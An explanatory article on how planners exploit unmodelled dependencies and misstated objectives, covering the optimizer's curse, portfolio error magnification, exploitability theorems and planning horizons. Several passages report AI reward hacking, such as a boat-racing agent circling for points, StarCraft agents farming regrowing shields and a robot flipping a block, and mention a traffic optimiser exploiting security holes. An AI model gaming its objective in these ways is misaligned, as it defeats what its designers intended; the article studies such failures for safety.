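# Model misspecification and specification gaming: how planners exploit unmodelled dependencies

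## What an unmodelled dependency is and how a planner exploits it

A planner is any process that searches over actions, policies (rules that fix what to do in each situation) or designs and keeps those that score best. Routing software is a planner, and so is an engineer who runs a thousand wing shapes through a simulator and builds the best one. The score comes from an objective, which states the goal in a form that yields a number. It usually also depends on a model, which is the planner's or designer's account of how actions lead to outcomes. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards), defines a model as anything that predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. By this definition, a table of typical driving times is a model.

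A dependency is a real influence of one quantity on another. It is unmodelled when the model treats that influence as absent or constant. Every usable model has many such gaps, and most are harmless. For example, a table of driving times can safely omit the phase of the moon. A gap becomes harmful when a plan scores well only because the model omits something that would spoil it. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation. This takes no cunning, since the planner only compares scores, some of which are too high, and picks the plans with the best ones.

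### Twenty vans and two roads

In this invented example, a dispatcher sends 20 vans across town every morning, by road A or road B. Road B is a wide ring road and takes 30 minutes however many vans use it. Road A is short but narrow, so when n vans use it, each takes 10 + 2n minutes. For years the dispatcher has sent 5 vans by A and 15 by B, so the logged time for A is 20 minutes (10 + 2 × 5). The dispatcher then loads the log into new routing software. The software's model fixes the travel time at 20 minutes for A and 30 for B, and its objective is to minimise total van-minutes.

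In this model, every van that switches from B to A saves 10 minutes. The software therefore sends all 20 vans by A and predicts a total of 20 × 20 = 400 van-minutes. Each van actually takes 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 minutes, for a total of 1,000 van-minutes. The old split, with 5 vans on A and 15 on B, took 5 × 20 + 15 × 30 = 550.

| Vans on road A | Total the model predicts | Total in reality |
|---|---|---|
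| 0 | 600 | 600 |
| 5 | 550 | 550 |
| 10 | 500 | 600 |
| 15 | 450 | 750 |
| 20 | 400 | 1,000 |

The model is exactly right about the old split, the only plan for which the dispatcher had data. The old split was also the best of the 21 possible ones. A sixth van on road A takes 22 minutes instead of the 30 it would have taken on road B, a saving of 8, but it slows the other five by 2 minutes each, a loss of 10. The model includes the saving, slightly overestimated, but not the loss. It therefore ranks the plans with five or more vans on road A in the wrong order, and the planner picks the worst plan available.

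The prediction gap is the value the planner predicted for its chosen plan minus the value the plan achieved. The software predicted that its plan would save 150 minutes compared with the old split, but the plan added 450 minutes, a gap of 600.

The dependency also exists on real roads, though they behave less neatly. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities in which Google Maps, on alternating days, steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. This changed the recommended route for under 2% of trips, and median speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%. The effect is small, but it shows that route recommendations change the travel times they are based on.

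Better information about current traffic would only partly solve the dispatcher's problem. If each van driver could see the true travel times and took the faster road, vans would keep joining road A until it also took 30 minutes, which happens at n = 10. The total would fall from 1,000 minutes to 600, which is still 50 more than under the old split, because no driver counts the delay imposed on the others. The other 400 minutes of the software's loss come from the stale entry for road A. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) analyses a more realistic two-route system, in which travel time rises with traffic density, and concludes that when drivers follow the app closely, a high share of app users is likely to make the network less efficient.

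### Why a longer log would not have helped

The number in the dispatcher's table could have been wrong for two reasons. The first is estimation error, which comes from limited or noisy data and shrinks as data are added. If the log covered only three mornings, and those happened to average 18 minutes, the entry would be too low, and ten thousand mornings would bring it to 20 minutes. The second is misspecification, an error in the form of a model, which more data of the same kind does not remove. Even with the entry at 20 minutes, the software would send all 20 vans by road A, because the model gives road A a constant travel time, and no constant is right for every n.

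Statisticians make the same distinction. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, and Cosma Shalizi's *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) calls it well-specified if the family contains the distribution that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) sets out the standard way to split a fitted model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best conceivable predictor. The estimation error is the part that separates the fitted model from the best member of the family, and it depends on the sample. The rest is the approximation error, the gap between that best member and the best conceivable predictor, which no sample affects.

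*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes well-specified models as "rarely seen in reality", so the important question is how large the misspecification is. The paper's results also explain why people keep using models they know to be wrong. It compares fitting a model and then optimising against it with a model-free method, which picks the decision that would have done best on average in the raw data. The model-based method does better when misspecification is small relative to the noise in the data, and the model-free method does better when it is large. A crude model can therefore suit a dispatcher who has three mornings of data but not one who has ten thousand.

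The words "of the same kind" matter in the definition because every morning in the log had 5 vans on road A. A single morning with 10 would have shown 30 minutes and refuted the constant. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a close parallel. (Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.) A planner who uses measured wind speeds to decide where to put windmills has to allow for the windmills' own effect, since enough of them in one area will slow the wind and make accurate measurements out of date.

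Data from the failed plan do not automatically repair the model either. After the bad morning, the dispatcher might change the entry for road A to 50 minutes, or to 35, the average of the two figures. Both exceed the 30 minutes for road B, so the software now sends every van by road B and correctly predicts a total of 600 van-minutes. That is 50 more than the old split took, but no van uses road A, so no new data show that its entry is wrong. Sutton and Barto explain that an error that makes the world look better than it is tends to correct itself, because the planner tries the apparent opportunity and finds it isn't there, while an error that makes the world look worse can persist indefinitely. In one of their experiments, a shortcut opened in a maze after 3,000 steps, and two of the three learning programs never found it.

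### False gains, conditional gains and delayed costs

An omission can raise a plan's score in three ways, and they differ in when the failure shows.

A false gain is a predicted benefit that does not exist, because the missing dependency cancels it. The 150 van-minutes were a false gain. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes another, in which a learned model of a robot arm predicted success for grasps that missed a cube, because in its predictions the cube "magically" attached to the arm.

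A conditional gain is a real benefit that lasts only while some unmodelled condition holds. If the dispatcher had built the table in August, a route past a school might have saved time every day until term began.

A delayed cost is a loss the planner suffers later, through a dependency its model omits. If loaded vans wear out a bridge on the quick route, the dispatcher saves time for two years and then has to send the vans on detours.

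Comparing the prediction with the result exposes a false gain but can miss the other two. In August the school route takes exactly as long as predicted, and so does the route over the bridge for as long as the bridge stands. A manager who audits the software for a month will reject the plan that sends 20 vans down road A but may well approve the other two plans.

How much a later loss counts also depends on the planner's horizon, or how far ahead it counts consequences. In reinforcement learning, the horizon is usually set by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. An outcome one step away has weight γ, an outcome two steps away has weight γ², and so on. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … sum to 1/(1−γ), known as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100. A short horizon and a missing dependency are separate defects, but they can produce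 the same behavior. A planner that models bridge wear accurately but counts only this month's minutes will also send the vans over the bridge.

### Who lacks the dependency

In the van example, the gap is in the planner's own model. The software scores plans using a table, and the scores are wrong because the table is wrong.

Other searches use no table. A dispatcher might try a different split each morning, time the vans, and keep any change that helps. This search would settle on 5 vans by road A, even if nobody involved knew the formula, because the measured times include the congestion. A manager who believed that road A always takes 20 minutes would not understand why trial and error kept leaving 15 vans on the slower road, because the search uses a dependency that is missing from the manager's model. Evolved circuits, which engineers obtained by testing candidates on physical chips,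 are the best-known laboratory case.

Scoring on real outcomes rules out false gains, except when a lucky measurement makes a nonexistent benefit appear in the timings. It does not protect against conditional gains or delayed harms. For example, the trial-and-error dispatcher who experiments in August will still choose the school route, because it is fast while school is out.

A simulator can be either the planner's model or the real environment, depending on its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If the purpose was to build a physical robot, the simulator is the planner's model and the sliding is probably a false gain. If the purpose was only to move a figure across a screen, the simulator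 is the real environment, the sliding works, and the only faulty account of the environment is the programmer's.

### A wrong account of the world and a wrong statement of the goal

The sliding robot is usually listed as an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what was intended. Specification gaming is also called reward hacking, although *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for what AI systems learn during training and studies specification gaming in deployment. Specification gaming differs from model exploitation in that the error is in the stated goal rather than in the model of the world.

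The van example can illustrate the difference. Suppose the software has the correct formula, with n now counting the vans on road A at the same moment, and still minimises van-minutes on the road. It releases the vans one at a time, so each has road A to itself and takes 12 minutes. The total is 240 van-minutes, exactly as predicted, but the last van leaves the depot nearly four hours after the first, and customers are angry. The model has no error, but the objective counted only time on the road when the dispatcher wanted parcels delivered early.

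The dispatcher presumably wrote that objective because all the vans had always left at eight, and when they do, fewer minutes on the road means earlier deliveries on average. The misstated goal rests on the false belief that departure times do not depend on the plan, so there was an unmodelled dependency after all, in the dispatcher's understanding of the problem.

The sliding robot exploited a simulator bug, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem, "a failure of abstraction", also arises in the real world. The designer reasoned with a simplified picture of the simulator's physics, the picture was wrong, and so the task was misspecified. Their hypothetical real-world analogue is a system that optimises traffic. Its designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough system might find some. Designers seldom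 state such assumptions, which are more likely to be "details that simply never occurred to the designer". Krakovna and colleagues argue from examples and do not estimate how many misstated goals start this way. Their examples fit, even the one that looks most like bad wording. In a block-stacking task, the designers rewarded a robot arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. The reward would have been adequate if lifting a block were the only way to raise its underside.

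*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases that shares an author with the DeepMind article, sorts reward hacking into flawed reward signals and insufficiently constrained environments. Designers usually respond to a flawed signal by changing what earns reward, and to a loose environment by fixing the bug or enforcing the missing rule. The paper calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", since reward and environment specify the task together. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded a learning program with the game's score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there indefinitely, and scored on average 20% more than human players. With a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the same reward would probably not have produced endless circling,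 so whether the reward was wrong depended on the course.

In a similar case in StarCraft II, researchers rewarded a team of programs for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Damage is a fair stand-in for winning only if it lasts, but some of those units regrow their shields, so the programs let them recover and shot them again.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats both failures as reversals, in which the model and reality, or the stated and the true reward, rank two policies in opposite orders. For any two policies that a wrong model puts in the wrong order, its proof constructs a wrong reward that reverses the same two in the real world. But a wrong reward can also cause reversals that no wrong model can. Suppose the true reward depends only on which action the planner takes, and each policy being compared always repeats a single action. The ranking then doesn't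 depend on how the world responds, so an error in the world model can't reverse it, while a reward for the wrong action can.

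## Why stronger search finds a model's errors

The dispatcher's software compared 21 ways of splitting the vans and picked the one its model overrated most. A weaker search would have done less harm. With n vans on road A, the model understates the total time by 2n(n − 5) van-minutes. Software that could move only one van from the old split would have been wrong by 12 van-minutes, and software that could move five would have been wrong by 100. The dispatcher's software could put all 20 vans on road A, and it was wrong by 600 van-minutes.

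That pattern is partly due to the example, where the error grows with the predicted savings. But picking the highest-scoring option favours overrated options even when the errors have no systematic direction.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In the paper, a decision maker has several options with unknown true values μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and an estimate V of each. The estimates are unbiased, which means that each would average out at the true value over many repeated analyses. A decision maker who takes the option with the highest estimate should still expect its true value to be lower than that estimate.

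In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because it falls below zero only when all three do, which happens one time in eight. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. This gap grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), are 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The gap is also proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the noise in the estimates doubles the gap.

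Ben-Haim's notes include a short general proof. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand step holds because no estimate is higher than V_c. The last expression averages to zero because V_b is an unbiased estimate of μ_b. The first expression is the prediction gap, so the average gap is zero or positive.

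The gap is smaller when the options are easier to tell apart. If the three options are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, the average gap and the chance of picking the best one are as follows:

| Separation Δ | Average prediction gap | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The gaps in the table come from a correction that Smith and Winkler issued in 2007. An error in their simulation had understated the curse, giving a gap of 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a separation of 1.

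Errors that all the options share do less damage. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field that all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good, but no plan gains an advantage over the others. Likewise, if unlogged roadworks add ten minutes to both of the dispatcher's roads, every predicted total is 200 van-minutes too low, but the software's ranking is no worse than before. A search can exploit an omission only if it makes the model overrate some plans more than others.

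The curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, but the choice itself may be sensible. Andrew Gelman stresses this in the 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, writing that the trouble is "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions". If the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

Choosing the option with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited by a commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, shows that the top-rated option can then be predictably the wrong one. Suppose one option is worth 1 and its estimate is almost exact, while ten others are worth nothing and their estimates have a standard deviation of 3. Each of the ten has a 37% chance of an estimate above 1, so there is a 99% chance that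 at least one of them gets a higher estimate than the good option. Plans unlike anything in a planner's data tend to resemble those ten, and a wide search finds many of them.

### Shrinking the estimates, and what shrinkage misses

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates as the noisy numbers they are. The decision maker starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the options' true values before the analysis, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the corrected value is

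m + w(V − m), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The correction shrinks each estimate towards m, and shrinks noisy estimates most.

Suppose there are again three options, but their true values vary with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimates' errors also have variance 1, so w is one half. The highest estimate now averages about 1.20, and the option with that estimate has an average true value of about 0.60, which matches the average corrected value. The correction remains accurate after selection because the corrected value is already the expected true value given the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so knowing which option was chosen adds no information.

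When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, shrinkage lowers the scores without changing their order, so the decision maker picks the same option but expects less of it. Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are more reliable than others. Under the same prior, the best of the ten worthless options has an average estimate of about 4.6, which shrinks to 0.46, while the reliable option's estimate stays close to 1, so the decision maker picks the reliable option.

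Now suppose the model overrates one option by 3 because it omits a dependency. The estimate is then the true value, plus 3, plus noise. The formula has no term for the 3 and multiplies the whole estimate by w, so when w is one half, the corrected value is still 1.5 too high on average. More data make this worse, because w rises towards 1 as the noise falls, and the error rises towards 3. After ten thousand mornings, for example, the dispatcher's entry for road A has almost no sampling error left, so shrinkage barely changes it.

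A decision maker could add some variance to the prior for omissions, with more of it for plans far from past experience. If those amounts are about right, the average gap closes again. But anyone who knows how large the omissions are and which plans they affect has already modelled part of what was missing. Ben-Haim asks more generally where the probabilities come from, and proposes a rule that doesn't use them. The decision maker sets the lowest acceptable result and picks the option that could be wrong by the most multiples of its typical error and still reach it. If the minimum is 6, an option estimated at 8 with typical errors of 1 beats an option estimated at 10 with typical errors of 5, since the first can be wrong by two typical errors and the second by less than one. But the rule still needs a typical error for each option, and that number also leaves out any omission nobody has thought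 of.

### Error magnification in portfolios

Investment managers have argued about this problem for decades. In mean-variance optimization, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, an investor supplies each asset's expected return and variance and the correlations between assets, and an optimizer finds the weights that give the best trade-off between return and risk. Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, criticized the method's "tendency to maximize the effects of errors in the input assumptions" and warned that the result could be worse than putting equal amounts in every asset. Michaud also granted that the method uses information more efficiently than many ad hoc methods and is better at fitting a portfolio to a client's constraints.

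*Can Optimizers Think*, from Michaud's firm New Frontier Advisors, explains that the optimizer puts too much weight on securities with large estimated returns, small estimated risk and low estimated correlations. Those are also the securities whose estimation errors are most likely to make them look better than they are.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. Two funds have the same true expected return, each has a standard deviation of 20% a year, and their correlation is 0.9. The score is expected return minus variance, so the best portfolio is an even split. If the estimated return of one fund is one percentage point too high, the optimizer puts 112.5% of the money into that fund and funds the excess by selling the other short (borrowing it and selling it). The predicted score of this portfolio is 0.31 points a year higher than that of the even split, but its true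 score is 0.31 points lower.

Mark Kritzman argued in a 2006 article, *Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?*, that critics had exaggerated the problem. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in a later book that Kritzman co-wrote, concedes that the mechanism is real and that adding asset classes usually makes it worse. But it argues that when assets are similar, small errors can shift the weights a great deal and still leave a portfolio that behaves much like the correct one. The two funds support this, since the absurd weights lost only about a third of a point.

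That is reassuring only if the errors are small, because the cost rises with the square of the error. With five years of returns on the two funds, the estimated difference between them would have a standard error of 4 points, and an error of 4 points costs 5 points a year. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 80 years of data.

Michaud replied in a 2019 comment, rerunning Kritzman's example of eight country indices with nearly identical returns. Michaud simulated investors who estimate their inputs from 60 months of returns, then scored their portfolios using the inputs that had generated those returns. At the lowest of three levels of risk aversion, the portfolio built with perfect knowledge scored 4.6, equal weights scored 4.5, and the optimized portfolios averaged 3.4. At the highest level, the scores were 0.9, 0.1 and −2.0. So Kritzman was right that the assets were close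 substitutes, since at low risk aversion perfect knowledge scored only 0.1 more than equal weights. But investors who tried to get that 0.1 by optimizing with estimated inputs scored on average 1.1 less than equal weights. In Kritzman's other example, with four dissimilar indices, Michaud found optimization little different from equal weighting. Michaud has a commercial interest, since the comment recommends a refined method that bears Michaud's name.

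*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) finds that optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights. It attributes the opposite result to poor inputs, because expected returns estimated over short rolling samples are often implausible. Michaud's 60-month samples are short, so both findings can be true. The two sides disagree mostly about how good an investor's inputs usually are.

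Neither side's simulations establish how much of the trouble comes from misspecification. *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) argues that extreme portfolios come more from modelling error than from estimation error, because analysts describe the investor's problem with little more than a budget constraint. In the two-fund case, a ban on short selling would limit the loss to 0.2 points however wrong the estimated returns were. The ban removes plans from the search without improving the estimates.

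### Any two models that disagree will reverse some pair of policies

The optimizer's curse is a result about averages, and its proof assumes unbiased estimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines when a wrong model can rank two policies in the wrong order at all, without averaging or assuming unbiased estimates.

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a planning problem. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state. The value J of a policy is its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

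J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is reality and T′ is the planner's model, the planner prefers π′ and would do better with π.

A model is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem is that every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent models is exploitable on any set of policies containing an open subset.

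Two models can fail to be equivalent without ranking any pair of policies in opposite orders, because one may score two policies as equal where the other separates them. A planner could safely optimise with a model whose only fault was to produce such ties. The theorem rules such models out, so it is more than the tautology that models which disagree will disagree.

A set of policies contains an open subset if it includes at least one policy for which every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Policies that choose actions at random can be changed in this way, because a planner can raise the chance of an action from 30% to 31%. The theorem still holds when bad policies are discarded. It applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best, and to the set of policies that are almost, but not completely, deterministic.

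The proof compares the slopes of the predicted and real values. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, p and q. Near the current policy, the model's predicted value rises by 3 for each unit of p and by 1 for each unit of q, while the real value rises by 1 for each unit of p and by 3 for each unit of q. Increasing either probability alone therefore raises both values. But raising p by 0.01 while lowering q by 0.02 raises the predicted value by 0.01 and lowers the real value by 0.05, so the old and new policies form a reversed pair.

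A planner can find such a step whenever the two gradients (the lists of slopes) point in different directions. If they instead pointed the same way at every policy in the open subset, the two models would rank all policies alike, which contradicts the assumption that they are not equivalent. This follows because the value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and an equation between such functions that holds on a small region holds on the whole space.

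The definition adapts an earlier one for rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but safe, because a set of rooms that earns more reward is never worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

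Skalse and colleagues proved the same impossibility for rewards on policy sets that contain an open subset. Their proof relies on a policy's value being linear in the reward. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, so proving the result for models required the argument from slopes, which also covers rewards.

The link between the two failures holds in one direction. If a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, there is also a wrong reward that reverses it in the real world. To construct this reward, we count how often each policy takes each action in each state of the real world, with discounting. The reward for an action in a state is the count for the worse policy, which the model wrongly prefers, minus the count for the better one. The worse policy then scores higher by the sum of the squared differences between the counts, which is always positive.

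The two problems differ further when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues show that an imperfect but unhackable reward then always exists, apart from some degenerate cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that there is no matching guarantee for models, using a counterexample of three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order. No model can be exploited in that case, so the counterexample doesn't show that finite lists of policies are dangerous. The paper leaves open which conditions would make them safe.

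### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

Any reversal counts under the definition of exploitability, however small. The dispatcher's model ranks sending six vans on road A above sending five, although five is better in reality by 2 van-minutes. The theorem treats this the same way as the reversal that loses 450 van-minutes by sending all 20. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if there are two policies where one model scores the first higher by more than ε and the other model scores the second higher by more than ε.

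With the tolerance in place, safety becomes possible for planners that do not look too far ahead. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model error, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any outcome of any one action. The safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is no longer than H, the model does not misrank any two policies by more than ε. When ε = 1, the maximum reward for one step, H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and reducing the error a hundredfold, to δ = 0.0001, allows 101 steps, about nine times as many.

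The proof starts from a known limit on the error in a model's estimate of a single policy's value, which is h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) for effective horizon h. Suppose the model scores one policy more than ε above another, but the first is actually more than ε worse. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. Such a reversal is therefore impossible when the limit is ε or less.

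A small example reaches the limit exactly. A walker on a ledge earns 1 for every step spent there and nothing after falling off. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% chance of a fall, but the model swaps these risks, so the planner chooses the dangerous action. At an effective horizon of 11, the planner predicts a return of 11 and gets 10 on average. At an effective horizon of 101, with the same error of one percentage point per step, it predicts 101 but gets only half that, 50.5.

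The square root in the formula arises partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total at stake grows. If a planner can accept a loss of 10% of the maximum total, instead of a fixed loss of 1, the same limit justifies a horizon of about 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 at δ = 0.0001.

The guarantee is weakest for errors caused by unmodelled dependencies. These can leave a model accurate almost everywhere but completely wrong in a few situations, as with the robot arm whose model predicted that cubes would attach themselves to it. Because δ is a worst case over all states and actions, one such situation is enough to bring it close to 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 then falls to 2 steps. Computing δ also requires the true probabilities, which a planner with an incomplete model does not have.

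A shorter horizon can help even when nobody can compute a safe one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separated the discount factor used for planning from the one used to judge the resulting plan. They generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, estimated a model of each from between 5 and 50 short runs of random actions, and judged every plan with γ = 0.99. On average, the best planning discount factor was well below 0.99 for every amount of data, which means it gave future rewards less weight than the true objective did. It rose as the data increased.

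Their explanation is that a longer horizon strengthens the search by giving the planner more policies to choose from. If the rewards are known and γ = 0, the same policy is optimal under every transition model, because only the best immediate reward in each state matters. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some transition model. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. With more candidates, errors in the model are more likely to mislead the planner, just as picking the best-looking of ten options disappoints more than picking the best-looking of three.

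Jiang and colleagues also proved a two-part upper bound on the total loss. The first part is the loss from ignoring later rewards, which falls as the planning horizon grows. The second is the loss from the model's errors, which grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)² and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this second part by at least 100, so keeping it constant would require at least 10,000 times as much data.

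The horizon is only one way to limit a search. In *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment, then forced the planner to act at random some of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the details of a model. Moderate randomness improved the results much as a shorter horizon did. They also proved that, for any set of policies and any wrong model, the loss from planning with the model is at most the loss from leaving good policies out of the set, plus twice the model's largest error about any policy in it. Adding a policy to the search can reduce the loss from leaving good policies out, but it can also increase the model's largest error.

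The errors in both experiments came from too little data, not from a missing dependency. When a model is misspecified, its largest error remains as data accumulate, and the theorem of Arumugam and colleagues then gives no reason to widen the search. A planner with a shorter horizon will also miss more of the losses that arrive later, and these experiments could measure that effect only because the true problem was known.

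### From a reversed pair to a bad choice

The exploitability theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will choose either option in it. For example, the dispatcher's model also wrongly ranks 12 vans on road A above 11, but the software sent neither number. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, calling hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking".

They add that the definition treats two different kinds of reversal alike. A policy that scores badly but would do a great deal of good is no threat, because an optimising planner is unlikely to find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The dangerous reversals involve policies that score well but do badly, and a search for high scores tends to find these. The optimizer's curse is therefore a reason to expect more trouble than the existence of a reversed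 pair alone implies. How much more depends on the planner and the problem, and only experiments can measure it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by what the planner does. The definition compares the optimised policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and counts reward hacking only when the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. The same test works for a faulty model. The dispatcher's software fails the test because it earns less true reward than the old split, which serves as the base policy.

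Both impossibility theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover problems with continuous quantities, such as the joint angles of a robot arm or the prices in a market. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves these problems to future work, along with those in which the planner can observe only part of the current state.

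## Why strategies chosen on short-term results can fail later

The dispatcher who sent 20 vans down a narrow road learned the result the same morning. When a model leaves out something else, the effects can take weeks or years to appear. A planner that keeps whichever strategy has done best so far may choose one only because its harmful effects haven't appeared yet.

### The vans that skipped their service

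In this invented example, a company runs 100 vans. Each week 5 are in the workshop for servicing and 1 has broken down, so 94 work. The company's model treats breakdowns as constant, so it predicts that ending the servicing will put 99 vans on the road, a gain of 5 van-weeks every week (a van-week is one van working for one week). But servicing keeps breakdowns rare. Without it, 1 van is out of action in the first week, and the number rises by 1 each week after that.

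| Week | Vans broken down | Vans working | Gain that week | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 6 | 94 | 0 | 15 |
| 8 | 8 | 92 | −2 | 12 |
| 11 | 11 | 89 | −5 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | −14 | −90 |

A four-week trial shows a gain of 14 van-weeks. That is less than the 20 the model predicted, but a manager who compares totals will still end the servicing for good. The new policy's weekly gain falls to zero in week 6, and its cumulative gain falls to zero by the end of week 11. After w weeks the cumulative gain is w(11 − w)/2, so comparing totals leads to the wrong decision in any trial shorter than 11 weeks.

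A planner with a short horizon can choose badly even if its model is correct. Suppose it must choose between servicing for ever and never servicing, and its model correctly predicts that breakdowns will keep rising by one a week without servicing. It will still stop servicing if its effective horizon is under 6 weeks, which means a discount factor γ below 5/6.

In general, a trial of length T favours strategies whose losses come after T. If two strategies have the same lifetime value, but one delays 10 units of loss until after the trial, that strategy scores 10 higher in the trial. The same is true of a pilot scheme, a quarterly review, or a training run that scores an AI agent as soon as it finishes a task.

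The harm from choosing a strategy on short-term results depends on how early and late results are correlated. Suppose a company tries ten strategies whose trial results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best result will average 1.54 above the mean. If later results are unrelated to trial results, the winner does about as well as the others afterwards, and the company keeps its gain of 1.54. But if strategies often do well in the trial by putting off costs, early and late results might have a correlation of −0.5. If late results also have a standard deviation of 3, because the period after the trial is longer, the winner's later results average 2.31 below the mean. Over both periods, the company then does 0.77 worse on average than if it had picked a strategy at random. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this effect can occur even when every trial result is measured exactly.

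### The Lucas critique

People change their behaviour when they learn of a new policy, and a model fitted under the old policy can leave that change out. Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). He was criticising the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. The equations in such a model describe how people decide what to buy, produce and invest. Those decisions depend on people's expectations, which depend partly on policy. A new policy therefore changes the equations, so a simulation that holds them fixed cannot show what the policy would do.

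One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When their own price rises, they cannot tell how much of the rise reflects demand for their goods and how much is general inflation, so they produce somewhat more. Across the whole economy this gives

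output above trend = c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose each percentage point of inflation above what people expect raises output by 0.5%, and people expect 2% inflation because it has averaged that for years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. A planner who treats expectations as constant will conclude that permanent 4% inflation would keep output 1% above trend. But the gain disappears once people expect 4%, and the planner would then need 6% inflation to get it back.

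The slope c can also change, because it depends on how much of a typical price surprise comes from a seller's own market. If general prices are as variable as relative prices, sellers treat half of a surprise as real demand. If a policy triples the variance of general prices, they treat only a quarter of it as real demand, and c halves.

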